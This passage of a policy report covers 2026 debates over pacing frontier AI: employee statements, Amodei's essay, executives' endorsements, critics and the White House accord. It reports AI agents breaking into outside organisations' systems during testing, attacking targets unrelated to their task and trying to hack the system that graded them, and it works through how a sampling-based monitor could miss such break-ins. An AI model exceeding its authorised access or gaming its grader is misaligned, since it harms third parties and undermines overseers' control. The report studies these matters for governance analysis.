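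Anthropic's staff may well be more worried, since the company has always recruited people who care about safety. But signing was also easier for them because their chief executive had signed and the company had endorsed the statement, and a few may have felt obliged to sign. A signature from someone at Google or Meta is somewhat better evidence of personal conviction, because neither company had publicly endorsed it. Excluding Anthropic's staff, 601 people signed on the first day, so the statement was more than one company's campaign.

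The list cannot show what most employees think. About 96% of the staff at the three companies in Trask's count had not signed by that evening. Some of them presumably disagreed with the statement, but others had not seen it, feared trouble at work or never sign petitions. A petition doesn't record disagreement, so only a survey of a random sample of staff could tell these groups apart.

The statement is better evidence about the people in charge of research. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta's AI division and the start-up Thinking Machines signed it, as did OpenAI's chief research officer and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of the base models behind Claude, wrote that the models do more of the work every month and that this has significantly sped up Anthropic's progress. These people are responsible for making AI more capable,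 so support for the statement was not limited to safety teams.

### Where the signatories differ

On the first day, 70 signatories (about 6%) added a public comment. People who comment are not typical of those who sign, so the comments show the range of opinion but not how common each view is.

Company leaders and staff disagree about whether it is time to slow down. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet, but wants the option to slow down in case automated research makes it dangerous. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, calls pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that the world may never need. David Clyde, who works on training models at OpenAI, is afraid of every path he can see that does not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, sees "nothing to lose from collectively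 slowing down". Danny Sawyer of Google disagrees with Bennett because he thinks a badly designed attempt could do more harm than good. He signed because he thinks a planned attempt would be better than one governments improvise in a crisis.

The signatories differ on what slowing down means. For Grace Atwood of Anthropic, it means moving more of the industry's effort into safety, not doing less research and development. Lauren Deason of Meta signed but asked for much more clarity about what pacing would involve.

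Leaders and staff also disagree about who should be in control. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic says that the risks are too serious to leave to voluntary commitments and wants binding regulation now. The Decoder reports that John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would prefer the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the US government steps in. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI calls his endorsement "conflicted" because he opposes regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain, and does not trust governments with such a powerful technology. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warns that many proposals for a pause would put AI under the control of a few.

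On China, Alex Zhao of OpenAI thinks that American companies could coordinate fairly easily and that an arms race between countries is the larger danger. His colleague Dylan Moore wants the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing down while competitors advance. Michael Thiessen of Google is more hopeful and says China has shown interest in cooperating on safety.

These people all believe that competition makes it hard for anyone to slow down alone. Jeff Klingner of Google argues that coordination becomes possible once everyone in the companies, and in both countries, can see that the others also want to slow down. But Moore's condition about competitors suggests that satisfying everyone would be hard.

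### Amodei's September essay

Forty-six days later, on September 12, Amodei dropped the "may" and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He gave two reasons.

Amodei pointed to two developments. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that was just as misaligned but more capable could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He does not see this as only OpenAI's problem, since similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere,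 including at Anthropic.

The reasons strengthen each other, because faster growth in capabilities leaves companies less time to fix a failure before it becomes catastrophic. The evidence for them is not equally good, since the attack on Hugging Face is a documented event, while the forecast of 6 to 12 months is Amodei's own judgement.

Amodei also says he did not favour the slowdown that others proposed in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from extra time with them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says researchers can learn from current models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk,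 if companies spent it on alignment.

Amodei is not asking for a halt. Companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier AI company gives a team of embedded evaluators, outside assessors such as METR who work inside the company, lasting access like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help to assess the alignment of finished models and of the process that trains them. Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.
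2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes how this might work: if a model can exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain rate, for example, it must pass specified alignment checks before development continues. Companies could also limit computing power, the design of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Because competitors who agree to restrict output may break antitrust law, Amodei says that some of this would need government mediation or a waiver.
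3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic's new commitment was to allow outside inspection. It did not promise in the essay to delay training a model or to limit how much its models improve. It makes sense for inspection to come first, because no company can rely on a rival's promise to slow down without some way to check it. But a company could welcome evaluators and still develop models at full speed.

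The steps also depend on one another more than the numbering suggests. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that US companies' lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. If they slow by more than that lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. By his reasoning, if the American lead is shorter than that, democracies cannot safely gain all of that time by agreeing among themselves, and China would also have to show some restraint.

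*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile article in The American Conservative, quotes Amodei as saying that regulating all US frontier companies is the most effective method of pacing, because regulation also covers companies that will not cooperate voluntarily.

### The endorsements of September 12

Leaders of the four biggest AI labs all spoke up that day, but they agreed to rather different things. Berkowitz nonetheless describes the day as nine hours in which the labs set aside years of feuds to endorse a slower pace.

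About an hour after Amodei published his essay, Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI business, quoted it on X and wrote "Dario is right." This was surprising because Musk had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. But he did not say whether Amodei was right about the danger, the need to slow down, or all three steps, and he did not offer evaluators access.

At 12:30 p.m. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and added that OpenAI had discussed few other topics as much in recent weeks. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea, and we will do the same". He was the only one of the three to add a promise by his own company, but he did not specify the evaluators, the starting date or the terms of access. Reece (2026), a developer who favours OpenAI's products, reproduces the reply in the blog post *Pacing the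 frontier* and remarks that the two men do not agree on very much.

Hassabis, by then the chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company Alphabet, did not respond until 7 p.m., when he wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that "the details need working through". According to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he linked the essay to his own July proposal for an industry-wide standards body. That month he had also written, in a passage Zvi quotes in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, that the technical risks were manageable, but "only if we give ourselves the time and space" to get the next step right. His support was consistent with his earlier statements, and he made no new promise for Google.

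Nobody from Meta appears in Berkowitz's account. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, soon welcomed "deliberate pacing" for the sake of alignment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. By the end of September 12, two companies had promised to admit embedded evaluators, and none had said how much it would slow its own development.

### How Altman and Musk qualified their support

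Two days later Altman wrote, "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'." He said progress would continue to be rapid, but slower than it could be because evaluations, monitoring and safety cases take time and resources, as Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals 'two ways AI progress could go very badly'* reports. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Altman said OpenAI now writes one before major runs of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) that it expects to increase capabilities significantly.

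Amodei had also ruled out a halt and said that progress would still seem fast, so he and Altman disagree less than the words "slowing" and "continuing" suggest. They differ on what counts as pacing. For Altman, a company is pacing itself when it spends time on safety work that it could have spent on capabilities. Its progress could still speed up from year to year, as long as it would have been faster without the safety work. Amodei's second step includes agreed limits on the rate of progress, which outsiders could check more easily because they would not need to guess how fast a company might otherwise have gone.

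Altman was also less insistent on government action at home. He welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements and was "excited" by ideas such as independent auditors. But he saw no need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before starting, according to ETV Bharat's *Sam Altman Warns Of Dystopian Results If AI Used To Impress Worldview* (2026). He thought government help was most clearly necessary for coordination between countries. This is compatible with Amodei's plan if Altman meant precautions each company can take alone, though these would not restrain a careless rival.

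Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This is one sign that he was willing to give something up for safety, but postponing a share sale is different from postponing a model, and the company may have had other reasons for the delay.

Altman's language grew stronger in the autumn. On November 30, the day Amodei published a second essay with principles for legislation, Altman published a blog post calling for limits on how smart superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) can become relative to humans. He proposed raising the limits as safety measures and human abilities improve. In the same post, he called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", as Landymore (2026) notes in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

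Musk never said exactly what he had agreed to, and his plans for SpaceXAI's Grok models suggested the opposite. Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight* reports that he was "cautiously optimistic" about matching the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI within two to three months. When someone objected that those rivals would have improved by then, Musk answered that his company would "keep accelerating" and could take the lead in about six months. He also thought the upcoming Grok 5 might be "better than anything".

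This is consistent with "Dario is right" if Musk would accept a limit on everyone but will not hold back until one exists. A company in third place also has a selfish reason to welcome a slowdown, since it can catch up while the leaders wait. Musk's forecasts suggest that he wants to go faster, but they are poor evidence of what SpaceXAI will achieve. In June he had promised a new model trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year, and the company did not keep to that schedule.

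### The companies' positions compared

The table compares the positions five frontier AI companies took in their 2026 statements. "Stated" means the company or its leader clearly took the position. "Partly stated" covers conditional support, general approval of Amodei's essay, and views that only senior employees expressed. "Not found" means none of these statements contains the position, though the company may still hold it.

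SpaceXAI gets partial marks for the essay's two central claims because of Musk's three words, but not for its specific proposals. Meta's partial marks are based on statements by its senior staff, especially Song, who wrote that governing AI requires transparent and verifiable evaluations. Meta gets no mark for wanting slower development, because the July signatories asked only for the option to slow down. Google DeepMind's mark for government requirements is based on Hassabis's proposal for a review before release. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* describes the proposed review, which would start as voluntary and could later become mandatory. Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but did not clearly ask for a law requiring outside inspection.

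| Company | Severe risk is real | Development should be slower | Outsiders should inspect | Government should require inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| OpenAI | Stated | Stated | Stated | Partly stated |
| Google DeepMind | Stated | Partly stated | Stated | Partly stated |
| SpaceXAI | Partly stated | Partly stated | Not found | Not found |
| Meta | Partly stated | Not found | Partly stated | Not found |

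## Why did they speak out then, and who disagrees?

In the eight weeks before the September endorsements, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that an AI model had broken into another organisation's computers during testing. AI research was also speeding up, a researcher's resignation alarmed the public, and members of Congress began to think AI safety could win them votes. Any of these could have prompted company leaders to speak.

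### The events of the summer

On July 16 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems, but did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Fortune (2026) reports that other AI executives pressed OpenAI to explain what had happened, and that the company promised a technical report on what it called an "unprecedented incident".

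That report came out in late August. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI found that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the attack, and concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. The distinction matters because stronger isolation can keep an agent off the internet but doesn't change its tendency to attack things nobody asked it to attack. Amodei was struck that the agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them.

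After searching the records of its own tests, Anthropic reported on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident involving an Anthropic model. Two days later, Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a security flaw after Irregular, an outside testing company, accidentally gave it internet access.

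The test conditions may make some of this less alarming. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's models were deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards. A misconfigured test environment let them onto the internet in the first three incidents, and in the British one the testers had given the model access on purpose. A model on sale to customers would have faced more obstacles. Still, nobody had authorised the models to enter those systems.

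Amodei's other concern, that AI was now speeding up AI research, is harder for outsiders to check because they cannot see how much faster a company's research goes with AI than without it. They can see striking results, such as the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, cites that solution as a further sign of how fast AI is moving.

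On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and published a post accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports his claim that AI developers sincerely think the technology may kill everyone before the decade is over. The post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

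Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had resigned with much the same message. But most of the earlier criticism was aimed at OpenAI, while Coxon came from Anthropic, the company best known for caution. Current employees also backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, according to Fortune (2026). Coxon also told Axios, in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he had left two months before any of his shares vested, which made it hard to accuse him of talking up the share price.

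Politicians had been paying attention since July. After OpenAI's admission, the Democratic congressman Greg Casar demanded mandatory independent safety testing, The National (2026) reports. A group of Republican state attorneys general also asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). A bipartisan bill from July would require AI companies to be able to throttle or shut down a model that poses a catastrophic risk. In early September, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. After Coxon resigned, with the midterm elections less than two months away, members of Congress begged the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to keep the chamber in session. Johnson answered that emergency legislation would lose the race to China, TheWrap reports.

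The Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, says that the consensus came after Coxon's resignation. The September endorsements did, but more than 1,200 employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier" six weeks earlier. Altman had also already told TIME in late August that OpenAI was slowing down, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026). Coxon's resignation helps explain why the leaders spoke that week, but not why they had come to favour a slower pace.

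### Did new evidence change their minds?

If evidence changed the leaders' minds, they should have changed position after it appeared, and they should be able to say what they learned. Amodei fits this pattern well. In 2023 he thought slowing down made little sense, and he names two later developments that persuaded him otherwise. Altman fits it fairly well. His TIME interview appeared in the same week as OpenAI's report on its own alignment failure, before Coxon had made the subject unavoidable.

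However, they already feared catastrophe. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed the extinction statement in 2023. The evidence could instead have changed their view of whether slowing down would help and how soon it was necessary.

Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, the summer changed what they were willing to say in public more than what they believed. Their public statements would look the same whether or not their beliefs had changed, so only private records could show which happened.

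New evidence explains Musk's support less well. He had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked AI companies to pause their largest experiments, so slowing down was not a new idea to him. He did not join the employees' statement in July 2026, and in his three-word endorsement in September he did not say what had changed.

### Did they want to shape or avoid regulation?

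The leaders spoke up when lawmakers became threatening, and they proposed something milder than the bills in Congress, as we would expect if they were worried about regulation. Berkowitz argues that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. TheWrap notes that Amodei's plan contains neither a ban on superintelligence nor a kill switch.

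The companies also had reason to expect regulation eventually, even if this Congress did nothing. ITPro's *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call* cites a University of Maryland study in which 85% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted a government agency to regulate and monitor AI.

But a company that simply wanted to avoid new rules could have kept quiet in September and let the president and the Speaker hold Congress back. Amodei instead asked governments to require rival companies to admit embedded evaluators. Alberto also points out that Amodei had been calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose his preferences.

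A wish to shape regulation explains Amodei's behaviour much better than a wish to avoid it. But someone who sincerely feared a catastrophe would also want to shape the rules, so this motive is hard to distinguish from a change of mind. Altman's case is more ambiguous. TheWrap, citing a report in The Information, says he believed the big companies would have to create a standards body without the US government's support. That could be an attempt to get ahead of Congress or a reasonable response to its seeming inability to act.

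### Were they protecting their image before going public?

If the statements were mainly for investors, the companies about to sell shares should have been the most outspoken, avoided anything that would hurt the sale, and lost interest once it was over.

Anthropic fits the first two predictions. When Amodei published his essay, the company expected to begin marketing its shares as early as mid-October. The analyst Carolina Milanesi told TheWrap that "the lab that sells itself on safety has to say something" because it was asking investors to pay for its credibility on safety. TheWrap adds that a call to slow down could lower Wall Street's expectations of how fast Anthropic should move.

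The essay did not delay the listing. On November 19 Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares at $83 each, the largest initial public offering on record, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. When trading closed that day, the company was worth about $1.75 trillion. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that its seven founders sold more than 23 million of the shares. Those shares were worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price.

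The founders have pledged to give 80% of their personal stakes to charity, so private greed is probably not their only motive. The company's need for money may matter more. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* puts its commitments for computing power and data centres at about $900 billion. Commitments that large give the company a strong reason to keep growing, however sincere its leaders are.

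Other facts do not fit the investor explanation well. Anthropic told investors that AI could have catastrophic consequences if developers lack adequate safeguards, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*, and that warning could have discouraged them from buying shares. Analysts at Morningstar, in *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, had warned that safety problems could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation and slower releases. Amodei also returned to the subject after the sale, publishing his second essay on pacing eleven days later, though that is too soon to show much.

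Two of the four leaders had no listing to prepare for. SpaceX had already sold its shares in June, and Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which has been public for two decades. The explanation is also hard to disprove, because if Anthropic had kept quiet before its listing, critics could have accused it of hiding the danger to protect its share price.

#### How much did OpenAI give up by waiting?

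OpenAI's decision looks like the opposite of Anthropic's. Altman said that "given everything happening with safety", 2026 would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public, as reported by Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. But OpenAI had been drifting towards 2027 for months:

- In June it filed confidentially for a listing but said that it might take a while. Later that month The New York Times reported that the company was leaning towards 2027, partly because SpaceX's shares had jumped and then tumbled after its own listing.
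- In July Altman told staff to expect a listing "within the next year". The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* thought he had good commercial reasons to wait, since OpenAI was burning cash and Anthropic's growth looked stronger.
- In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", though she left open an earlier date.

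OpenAI also had financial reasons to delay its IPO. Its quarterly operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion while revenue rose only from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). It had raised $122 billion in March, so it did not urgently need more money.

By September, Altman was giving up little more than the option to list in the last months of the year. OpenAI would probably have waited anyway, so the delay is weak evidence that it put safety ahead of money. But Altman's reason predated September. In June OpenAI had said that some things it wanted to do would be easier as a private company, and in July Altman linked a possible delay to progress on self-improving AI.

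Amodei seems to have changed his position mainly because of new evidence, while politics and Coxon's resignation seem to best explain the timing of the endorsements. The listing probably made Anthropic more eager to be seen as the careful company, but it explains little about the others. Musk's support is still the hardest to explain.

### Is the danger real?

The most prominent business leader to reject the warnings was Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips power most AI systems. He resigned on November 12 for unrelated reasons, according to Nairametrics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns as company appoints Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). Huang acknowledged Coxon's courage but said the panic created a false choice, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). He called the predictions irresponsible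 and said they were not based on science in an interview reported in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026).

Huang put the chance that the world ends by 2030 at 0%, according to *Αφεντικό της Nvidia*, an article on the Greek news site Dnews. He also argued that companies are already legally liable for cyber damage and other harm, that governments should apply existing liability laws first, and that nobody should use doomsday stories to escape them.

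This is partly right, since Hubinger offered his 10% as a personal view and there is no accepted scientific method for calculating such a number. But the lack of a method is a reason to distrust any precise figure, including zero.

The two sides were also talking about different periods. Coxon warned about the end of this decade, while Hubinger's estimate covers the next ten years. Altman combined the two when he told Fortune that it was unacceptable to take "a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade". Someone who expects most of the danger to come after 2030 could agree with Huang that the world will survive until then and still share Hubinger's estimate.

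People disagree about what the summer's incidents mean. Amodei takes them as a warning of what more capable agents could do. A sceptic can accept that the incidents happened but expect companies to fix the misbehaviour before models become that capable. Alberto observes that the hacks could be due to uncontrollable technology or to ordinary negligence across the industry. If the cause was negligence, the existing laws Huang points to might deal with much of it, because companies that have to pay for damage will test more carefully. Liability works much less well for a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

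Huang had a financial interest in fast AI development, just as Amodei had one in Anthropic's reputation for caution. Huang replied that Nvidia's value depends on releasing its products safely. Its value probably does depend on avoiding ordinary faults, which customers notice and punish, but less on avoiding a rare catastrophe that would harm everyone.

### The dismissal from the White House

President Trump's objection was more political. Asked about AI risks on a trip to Ireland, he blamed "negative forces" for raising things that would not happen and said that "whoever wins with AI wins". On September 14 he phoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience over speakerphone that "the whole thing is a hoax". He suggested that political opponents or China might be behind the criticism. ITPro reports that in a social media post he called the pushback a "sick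 conspiracy" and accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'".

Trump offered no technical argument about whether AI agents could escape human control. He conceded in the same call that "we have to be careful", and his administration had invited AI companies to discuss a voluntary framework for cybersecurity testing in August. Vice President JD Vance and other leading Republicans were more cautious, according to Taha's *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body*. Trump's resistance mattered mainly because Amodei's plan needs the government's help to let competitors coordinate legally and to negotiate with China.

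Late on September 12, David Sacks, a former Trump official who is influential in Silicon Valley, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or election-season manipulation.

Sacks was asking the companies to make a sacrifice, which would be better evidence than an essay. But refusing his dare would not prove what he says it would. A company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down may still refuse to slow down alone, because it expects careless rivals to take its place. Sacks was also promoting the argument that a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up, so by his own reasoning he was daring the companies to do something harmful.

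His challenge is harder to dismiss if OpenAI and Anthropic are far ahead of everyone else, as Alberto believes. Each could then slow down a little without a third company overtaking it. Altman had partly accepted the point when he said that OpenAI could act without waiting for a law.

### The response in China

Chinese companies had no comparable moment of alarm, according to Berkowitz. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

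That is a hostile reading, but Amodei's own text partly supports it. He says a coordinated strategy would allow more time for safety work without giving up the United States' lead in AI, and he wants democracies to agree among themselves before or while they approach authoritarian governments. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should help preserve that lead.

Amodei does suggest agreements that would ask less of both sides. The Los Angeles Times lists them from easiest to hardest:

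1. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons.
2. Tests before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body.
3. A "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves.
4. A substantial limit on the overall rate of AI development, or even a pause.

Amodei bases the speed limit on Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with its deterrent. He thinks a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". This depends on whether each side can check what the other is doing, which he admits would be difficult.

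But later in September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two governments had agreed to set up a dialogue on AI, in which they would inform each other about risks and help to limit them, according to Dnews. This falls far short of agreeing to a speed limit on AI development, but it makes the first two kinds of agreement somewhat more plausible.

### Those who think pacing is too weak

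Some critics objected to the September plan because AI companies would keep building the technology they had just described as a threat to everyone. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon joined a protest outside its headquarters and called for a ban on self-improving AI. An open letter that week condemned the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good". Sanders and Casar's bill goes further than Coxon's demand, since it would outlaw superintelligence however developers produced it.

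Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Associated Press that the coordination needed for a voluntary slowdown is "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. She would rather governments held companies responsible for the risks they create and limited the electricity, water and other resources available to data centres. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, agrees that AI needs guardrails but does not want the largest American companies to write them.

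Coxon and Hubinger largely agree about the danger, but one left Anthropic and the other stayed. Amodei defends continuing by arguing that if careful companies stopped, either the world would lose the benefits of AI or authoritarian governments would build it. Supporters of a ban can point to Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. If researchers don't find one in the time gained by pacing, the companies will face the same danger a year or two later.

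## What did companies promise in the White House accord and the Paris Call?

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies signed two voluntary joint agreements on safety, one with President Trump and one with a group of mostly European governments. In both, they agreed to some form of outside assessment but kept most of the choices about how it would work, and they did not promise to slow down.

### The text of the accord

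Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, fifteen days after he called the warnings about AI a hoax. The accord covers the frontier models that companies already train and sell, not future machines far more capable than people. "Super intelligence" in its title means AI, since Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

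The text takes up one page. Its core is four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes:

1. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
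2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of checkers, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They said it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time, but they are committed to them either way.

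The clause about hacking plainly responds to the summer's incidents, and the internal team fills a gap that Stelling and colleagues had found in most companies' safety frameworks. Under the accord, internal warnings should also reach a board committee, which matters because executives may not act on them. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

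In other ways the accord covers less than the commitments the Biden White House obtained in 2023. Its four layers include no promise to publish reports on new models, protect unreleased weights or share information about risks.

### Who signed and who did not

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for SpaceXAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for OpenAI while Altman was giving the keynote at its developer conference.

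Signing was a bigger step for SpaceXAI than for most. The company had never joined the 2023 commitments, and Musk had endorsed Amodei's essay two weeks earlier without offering outsiders any access. Meta had also made no company-wide promise of outside inspection in the summer's statements. Huang had put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at zero, but signing did not contradict that view, because someone who expects no catastrophe can still want a company to test its products.

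Other executives came to the White House meeting but did not sign. Hindustan Times names Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir. Microsoft and Amazon are the most important non-signatories, since both develop their own AI models and had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments.

The people who signed the accord or helped arrange it disagreed about what they had achieved. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg described it as a starting point for industry-wide standards.

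### What the accord leaves out

The accord contains no penalties. It also puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and creates no certification system, as Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains. The signatories named no auditors and set no technical standards for what an auditor must test. Business Standard adds that there is no single testing method, so two companies could pass their audits after very different examinations.

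The four layers don't require a company to publish what its auditor finds, and the accord doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release. The board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes problems. A strong-minded committee might delay a model until that happens, but the company could also release the model and fix it later. In Seoul, by contrast, companies had promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

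Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* collects critics' reactions. Luiza Jarovsky, who writes on AI governance, noted that the signatories did not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls", or propose a way to measure them. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, said the accord lets companies define safety on their own terms. The psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that it does not mention pacing, which Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had endorsed 17 days earlier. The accord includes a looser version of Amodei's first step, outside evaluators, but omits his second, agreed limits on the rate of progress.

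Trump called the accord "morally binding", and in the ordinary sense it is, because the executives gave their word in public. Customers, employees and the president can hold a broken promise against a company. No court can order a company to comply with the accord itself, but the Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat a broken public promise as deceptive.

Moral pressure works only if people find out that a company has broken a promise, which is hard when the company can keep its audit results private. The president could also put pressure on a company in other ways, such as withdrawing government business, but the accord does not commit him to doing so. He told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to Hindustan Times, he was also considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not say who would sit on it or what it could do.

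### How a company could keep its word and change little

The third promise is the closest to outside regulation. Each company agreed to have an outsider carry out "independent assessments of whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", though a company could fully comply without becoming much safer.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company that held back its model for 60 days, signs the accord. Its AI agents carry out 200,000 tasks a week on its own computers. Larkfield already has a program that searches a random 1% of these tasks for attempts to reach outside systems, and an employee who reads the alerts within 30 days. The company writes both practices down and calls them its controls. Then it pays a consultancy to spend two weeks a year checking them.

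The consultants find that the program examined 2,000 tasks every week and that the employee never missed the 30-day limit, so they truthfully report that the controls are operating as intended. Larkfield has kept its promise, but its spending on consultants is all that has changed. An agent that broke into another company's computers during a single task would still have a 99% chance of escaping examination. Even an agent that did so in 50 separate tasks would have about a 60% chance of having none of them examined. And if the program did raise an alert, the employee might not read it for a month.

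The main problem is the phrase "as intended", because Larkfield decides what is intended. The auditor checks whether the company does what it meant to do, but not whether that is enough. The Illinois law described earlier has the same gap. The table shows how Larkfield could interpret each part of the promise and what wording would rule out that interpretation.

| Words in the accord | The least Larkfield could do | Stronger wording |
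|---|---|---|
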